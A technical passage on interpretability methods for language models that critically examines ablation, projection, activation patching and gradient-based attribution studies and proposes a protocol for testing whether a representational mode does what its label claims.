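| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 25 of 28 | "explain", "fact", "only", "alone" | "indeed", "truly", "correct", "sure" |

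Clear words of agreement appear only at Qwen's negative ends. "Only" and "alone" appear at the negative ends in Llama and at the positive ends in Qwen. Because the signs are arbitrary, a combined list of ten positive ends has no single meaning unless a common rule sets the signs first.

Because the contrast was always taken in the same order, centring also removed the average difference between the model following the user and keeping its own answer. The components describe how the 200 questions differ from each other, and much of that variation may concern the content of the answer options. Sycophancy can still affect the components if some questions produce a stronger contrast than others.

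The code tokens may also reflect the lens more than the components. They appear in the examples for Gemma and Llama but not in those for Qwen, whose components come from the layers closest to the output, where the logit lens works best. Three models are too few to settle this, and Chen and colleagues selected the examples. Reading the same components with a Jacobian lens, alongside random directions from the same layers, would help show where the code tokens come from.

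## Does intervening on a mode confirm its interpretation?

A good description lets us predict a mode's scores on new text, but later layers may not use those scores. To test this, researchers change the activations along the mode's direction while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. An effect of the predicted kind supports the interpretation but doesn't confirm it, because any large disturbance can change the output. A mode that the model uses may also show little effect if later layers compensate for the change.

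The studies below edit directions in the states, modes of a fitted map, whole layers or single components. None edits a mode of layer updates, so they mainly help us decide which tests to trust.

### Four edits along one direction

Let v be a unit vector, D a layer's update for one token, D̄ the layer's mean update and h the state after the layer. There are four basic edits:

| Edit | New state | What it tests |
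|---|---|---|
| Remove the mode from the update | h − [vᵀ(D − D̄)]v | whether this layer's writing along v matters |
| Remove it from the state | h − (vᵀh)v | whether anything along v matters at this point, whichever layer wrote it |
| Replace it with the value from input A | h + (vᵀh_A − vᵀh)v | whether A's value brings A's behaviour with it |
| Add a multiple of v | h + αv | which way the output moves, and how far |

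Suppose the state has a coordinate of 40 along v before the layer, and the layer adds 3, compared with 1 on average. Removing the mode from the update replaces the 3 with the average of 1, which lowers the resulting coordinate from 43 to 41. Removing the mode from the state lowers it to 0. If the average token has a coordinate of 42, later layers rarely receive a 0, and the unusual value itself may cause the damage. Setting the coordinate to 42 avoids this problem and changes the coordinate by only 1.

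Either removal can have the larger effect. If the embedding supplied the 40 and later layers respond only to whether the coordinate is large, editing the update does nothing and editing the state does a lot. But if a layer writes −3 to cancel an earlier +3, the state has nothing along v to remove, while removing the −3 from the update restores the +3. An interpretation of an update mode is about what a layer writes, so editing the update tests it more directly.

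### How later layers restore what was removed

An edit at one layer changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may restore the removed content. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore takes a direction found at layer 40 of an 80-layer model and removes it from the states at every layer.

Other parts of the model can also compensate for an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer, another often makes up for part of the lost effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads across several model families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. So if ablating a component has a weak or even reversed effect on one prompt, that is poor evidence that the model doesn't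 use it.

Rushing and Nanda describe two mechanisms that can partly offset the effect of removing part of a model's computation. The first is the final normalisation. The state (3, 4) normalises to (0.6, 0.8), but if we remove the first coordinate, (0, 4) normalises to (0, 1). The second coordinate grows by a quarter, which partly offsets the loss if both coordinates favour the same word. The second mechanism is small sets of neurons that normally erase part of a head's output and erase less when the head is removed.

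We can measure restoration along v by comparing vᵀh in the edited and normal runs at each later layer. If the edit lowers vᵀh by 5 at layer 10 and the gap has shrunk to 1 by layer 14, later layers have restored four fifths of what was removed. Removing the component along v at every layer prevents this, but later layers can still compensate along other directions. It also removes anything unrelated that other layers write along v.

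The result of an intervention also depends on which output is measured. At the last layer, a change δ in the state changes the logits by Wδ (leaving out normalisation), where W is the output matrix, so a change for which Wδ is small has little effect on the logits. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that this limits only what can be learned from the output, since such a direction may still affect computation inside the model. For example, it may affect a prediction ten words later and leave the next word unchanged.

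### Removing directions in a name-completion task

Dhor and Chen compared principal directions with Koopman modes, the eigenvectors of their fitted layer map. They used indirect-object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Paul reached the office, Paul handed the keys to", where the right answer is Anna. They measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.23 in GPT-2 Small over 4,096 prompts. A difference of 3.23 makes the right name about 25 times as likely as the wrong one.

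Removing directions from the states at layer 9 reduced the difference as follows:

| Directions removed | 8 directions | 32 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Principal directions | 60% | 67% |
| Koopman modes | 25% | 41% |
| Random directions | under 7% | under 7% |

Even a 60 per cent reduction leaves a difference of 1.29, which still favours the right name by more than three to one.

The gap between principal and random directions is less informative than it looks, because removing the principal directions disturbs the state much more. Eight random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold about 1 per cent of the variance on average, while the leading eight principal directions hold more than any other eight could. A fairer control would move each state in a random direction by the same distance that removing the principal directions moves it. The Koopman modes were also at a disadvantage because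 they describe functions of the state, so Dhor and Chen had to fit a map back into the residual stream, which had a median relative error of 0.23.

The modes clearly affect the task, but this doesn't establish what they represent. Earlier research had traced the task to specific attention heads, including "name movers", which copy the right name to the output. Dhor and Chen looked for modes that span the directions these heads write. Even with 96 of the 128 modes, the alignment was only 0.26, compared with 0.125 for random subspaces and a target of 0.8. A label might not even hold for a new sample of text, since the agreement between selections of modes was only 0.29.

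Dhor and Chen also removed 32 directions at layer 9 and every later layer. The reduction was 27 per cent for the modes and 34 per cent for the principal directions, less than the 34 and 44 per cent they report for removal at a single layer. If later layers had simply rewritten the lost content, repeated removal should have had a larger effect. The effect may have been smaller because some later heads write against the right name, so removing their output along these directions helps the model. The single-layer figures also differ from those in the table, so the two experiments probably used different settings.

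### Variance and importance

The importance of a direction depends on how far the states vary along it and how strongly the output responds. Suppose we replace every token's coordinate along v with the average. If the changes are small and their first-order effects cancel out, the model's loss rises by about

½ × variance along v × curvature of the loss along v

Ablating a direction with a variance of 100 and a curvature of 0.001 adds 0.05 to the loss. Ablating one with a variance of 1 and a curvature of 1 adds 0.5, despite its smaller variance. Ablation measures the combined effect of variance and curvature, while adding a vector of fixed length measures only the effect of curvature.

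Salfati similarly defines importance as variance times sensitivity. In GPT-2, sensitivity was about equal across all 768 dimensions while variance was highly concentrated, and Salfati concludes that importance is spread widely. This doesn't follow, because if sensitivity were equal along every principal direction, importance would be proportional to variance and just as concentrated. The conclusion could still hold if sensitivity was measured along the original coordinates, since each coordinate mixes many principal directions and could hide large differences in sensitivity between them.

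Salfati also compared two sets of 128 directions halfway through Mistral, a model with 4,096 dimensions. One set had the most variance, and the other correlated best with the output of a block near the end. They overlapped by 4 per cent, hardly more than the 3 per cent expected for random subspaces. However, the second set's R² for predicting that output was only 23 per cent higher. If this is a relative difference, the high-variance directions still achieved about 81 per cent of the other set's R².

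*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports a starker contrast. Removing the eight directions with the most variance changed the output by 0.12 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.56 for eight random directions. Dhor and Chen found the opposite ordering. The difference may come from the very long vectors at the first token. If they supply most of the variance, replacing an ordinary token's coordinates along the leading directions with typical values would change that token's vector very little. Dhor and Chen also measured a single choice between two names, and principal directions computed from such prompts would tend to describe how the names differ. Variance can therefore help identify the directions that matter for one task but be a poor guide to those that matter for the model's output as a whole.

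### Replacing a layer with a token-by-token approximation

Yoo tested the part of a layer update that a local linear approximation misses. For each sampled token, Yoo fitted a linear map to the 64 tokens with the most similar states. The map approximates the sampled token's next state from its current state, without using information from the other tokens in its text. Yoo then replaced the real next state with the approximate one, ran the remaining layers and measured the change in the output probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

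Tokens with larger approximation errors tended to have larger output changes. The average rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models. It was 0.87 and 0.61 in two Mamba models, which have no attention, and only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo concludes that the computation that matters is concentrated in the part the maps miss.

But a larger error is also a larger disturbance. For small errors, the divergence grows with the square of the error's length, even if the error points in a random direction. Yoo's averages for linear maps follow this rule closely:

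| Size of error | Average relative error | Output change | Output change predicted from the first row | Rank correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.18 | 0.00061 | 0.00061 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.43 | 0.00273 | 0.0035 | 0.59 |
| High | 0.62 | 0.00750 | 0.0072 | 0.06 |

So the growth between groups is about what we would expect from errors with no special content. To show that the missed part matters more than its size suggests, we would need to add random errors of the same length to the same tokens. Yoo reports no such control. The experiment also never removes the approximated part while keeping the rest, so we can't tell from it which matters more.

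The fitting method also complicates the interpretation. With 64 examples and at least 512 coordinates, a linear map can usually fit every example exactly. Unless the fit was further constrained, the error partly measures how much a token differs from its neighbours, which may have little to do with attention or any other specific computation.

In one of the study's comparisons, small neural networks approximated the layers slightly less accurately than the linear maps (an average error of 0.43 against 0.41) but changed the output only about half as much (0.0019 against 0.0036). Explained variance would rank the linear maps higher, even though the neural networks preserved the model's predictions better. Among the linear maps' largest errors, an error's size barely predicted how much it changed the output.

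### What projection leaves behind

Removing a direction named after a concept may leave the concept in the state. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with maths problems translated into eleven languages. The researchers built "language subspaces" in two ways, from the average state for each language and from the differences between translations of the same problem, and removed them from the states of four models. They then tested two kinds of linear classifier on how well they recognised the language from the edited states. The frozen classifier was trained on the original states, and the retrained classifier on edited ones. The table gives their accuracy after ten directions were removed, with the language subspace built from the averages.

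| Model | Frozen, language subspace removed | Frozen, leading principal directions removed | Frozen, random directions removed | Retrained, any of these removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 34% | 29% | 100% | 100% |

The retrained classifiers were at least 99.7 per cent accurate in every test, even with up to 100 directions removed. Guessing would be about 9 per cent accurate.

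Suppose French states lie at (10, 1) and German states at (−10, −1). If we remove the first coordinate, a frozen classifier that relies on it fails, but a newly trained one can use the second. So the frozen classifier's failure shows only that the edit disrupted one way of reading the language. It doesn't show that the removed subspace was specific to language, because removing the principal directions, which Punglia and colleagues found without language labels, disrupted the classifier about as much.

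Punglia and colleagues ran the classifiers on the edited states without passing those states to later layers, so the test doesn't show whether the model uses what remains. To study behaviour, they separately weakened or strengthened the subspaces in Qwen2.5-7B during generation. The most accurate of the 37 settings raised accuracy from 62.8 to 65.8 per cent. But the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8 to 80.6 per cent, and the share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6 to 53.8 per cent.

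The improvement in maths accuracy does not by itself show that the edit removed language "noise". Punglia and colleagues got a similar gain without editing activations, by giving the model worked examples in English. Average accuracy in nine other languages rose by 1.8 percentage points, while use of the requested language fell by 65 points. The edit may have worked mainly by moving the model towards answering in another language, so a test should also measure outputs that would stay the same if the interpretation were correct.

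### Patching can create an effect

Patching replaces a coordinate with its value from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can produce an unnatural combination of values, even though patching seems gentler than removal because each value occurs naturally.

Take a part of the model with two coordinates. The first is 2 for input A and −2 for input B, but nothing downstream reads it. The second is 0 for both inputs, but would raise the output if it were positive. The activations are then A = (2, 0) and B = (−2, 0). Patching from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2 gives

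(−2, 0) + [√2 − (−√2)]v = (−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)

The second coordinate is now 2, and the output rises, but patching either coordinate alone doesn't change the output. The direction v distinguishes the inputs because of a coordinate that doesn't affect the output, and patching along v changes the output through a coordinate that was inactive. Removal can go wrong in the same way, because removing v from A gives (1, −1), which lowers the output.

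Makelov and colleagues found such directions in the hidden layer of MLP blocks by searching for the direction whose patch has the strongest effect. These layers are especially prone to the illusion. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP's output matrix reduces 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions have no effect on later computation. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, and they found a direction there for the position of a name that also passed other tests of its role.

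In this example, PCA would return the first coordinate rather than v, because the second coordinate doesn't vary. Patching the first coordinate has no effect. However, a researcher who rotates or combines modes until one strongly affects the output can produce the same illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's natural activations can lie partly along directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful description may include such directions. They also argue that Makelov and colleagues' patches in the MLP layers failed to find any relevant structure, because they switched the model to the predicted name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, although GPT-2 solved the original task 91.6 per cent of the time.

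Their main counterexample is a small network that turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. The test for an illusion splits the direction (0, 0, 1) into a part the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part it reads, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the second part gives an output of only 1.8, so the test seems to reject a direction that does carry the signal.

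This result depends on the length of the second part, which is about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a unit vector. If the part is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 and the direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues note that the original code did rescale, but they state that this would make the apparent illusion worse, which the arithmetic contradicts. The example doesn't show that the test is reliable either, because in a network with a single output number, patching along the rescaled part always gives the same result as replacing the whole vector, so suspicious directions pass too.

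Both papers leave open whether the model uses these directions when nobody edits it. A successful patch shows that a direction can control the output. Showing that the model normally uses it also takes evidence from unedited runs, for example that particular heads write along the direction and that later components read it.

### Predicting ablation effects from gradients

Testing every mode in every layer requires many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient of the loss by the planned change in the activation. It needs only one backward pass for all components, but it assumes the loss changes linearly with the activation.

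McCann compared these estimates with measured effects in the small bracket-matching transformer, ablating each component by replacing its output with its average. The correlations for five seeds were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59, so in three of the models, components with higher estimates tended to have lower measured effects.

Near a minimum, the gradient is small and may have the wrong sign for a large step. For example, if the loss is x² and the activation x is 0.1, the gradient is 0.2. The linear estimate of the change in loss from replacing 0.1 with −3 is 0.2 × (−3.1) = −0.62, but the actual change is 9 − 0.01 = +8.99.

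Integrated gradients average the gradient along the straight path between the two values. In the example, the average gradient is −2.9, which gives −2.9 × (−3.1) = 8.99, the exact effect. With 32 points on the path, McCann obtained correlations above 0.9995 for all five seeds. In Pythia-70m, the correlation was 0.98, versus 0.05 for attribution patching, but this comparison covers only six layers and eight short texts.

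Integrated gradients is largely guaranteed to match the measured effect of ablation, because adding up the gradient along a path always gives the difference between its ends, and one end of this path is the ablated model. Using 32 points introduces only a small error. McCann acknowledges this and treats the agreement as a check on the software rather than evidence about the mechanism. For a single component, the method also needs 32 passes with gradients, while measuring the effect directly takes one ordinary run.

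A prediction from one model to another can fail. McCann aligned the seeds' weights and used the effects in the first seed to predict those in the others. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, below the threshold of 0.99 set in advance.

### A protocol for testing a mode

Suppose we think that a mode in layer 12 marks the end of a sentence. A reasonable test would have five parts:

1. **Fix the prediction in advance.** Choose the layer, the edit, the output measure and the smallest effect that would count. For example, removing the mode from the update at full stops should lower the probability of a capital letter next by at least 10 percentage points, and should hardly affect the choice between "he" and "she" elsewhere.
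2. **Compare with random and equal-variance directions.** If the effect exceeds that of all 99 random directions, the p-value is 0.01. The equal-variance control checks whether any direction with as much movement would do the same.
3. **Try both signs.** Adding αv and −αv should move the output in opposite directions, with α kept within the range of the mode's natural scores.
4. **Use new inputs.** Find and label the mode on one set of documents, then test it on others, including different kinds of writing.
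5. **Repeat the test in a second seed.** Extract the modes again, match them by their scores, and apply the same prediction and threshold.

For the second step, we can often build an equal-variance direction from two other modes. If our mode has a variance of 10 and two other modes, v₁ and v₂, have variances of 16 and 4, the direction (v₁ + v₂)/√2 also has a variance of 10. This doesn't work for the leading mode, because no other perpendicular direction has as much variance. For that mode, we can instead move each token in a random direction by the magnitude of its own score, which makes the disturbance equally large.

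Checking that the random edits have an effect is also worthwhile. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 out of 50 answers in one half of the data and 44 out of 50 in the other, but left the behaviour under study intact. The paper compares the edits on the same questions, so differences in question difficulty don't affect the comparison, and repeats the test with the fitting and testing halves swapped.

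For the third step, let f₊ and f₋ be the changes in the output measure after adding αv and −αv. Then

directional effect = (f₊ − f₋)/2, common effect = (f₊ + f₋)/2

Changes of +1.2 and −0.8 give a directional effect of 1.0 and a common effect of 0.2, which fits the interpretation fairly well. Changes of +0.9 and +0.7 give a directional effect of 0.1 and a common effect of 0.8, which suggests general disruption. Ahmad and colleagues report that scaling single directions of a model's weight matrices shifts its predictions between "he" and "she". This is the kind of directional control this step is meant to detect, although their directions come from the weights and not from layer updates.

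Xu's experiments on attention heads are a useful guide for the controls and the second seed. In a model with 51 million parameters, ablating four selected heads lowered accuracy on recalling a code word from about 96 to 20 per cent, while ablating four random heads in the same layer had no effect. Xu trained this model from six seeds, and each version learned the task with different heads. In a second seed, a mode could likewise appear in another layer or other heads could write it, so an intervention that fails at the original location wouldn't refute the interpretation. The matched mode in the second seed should still have the predicted effect.
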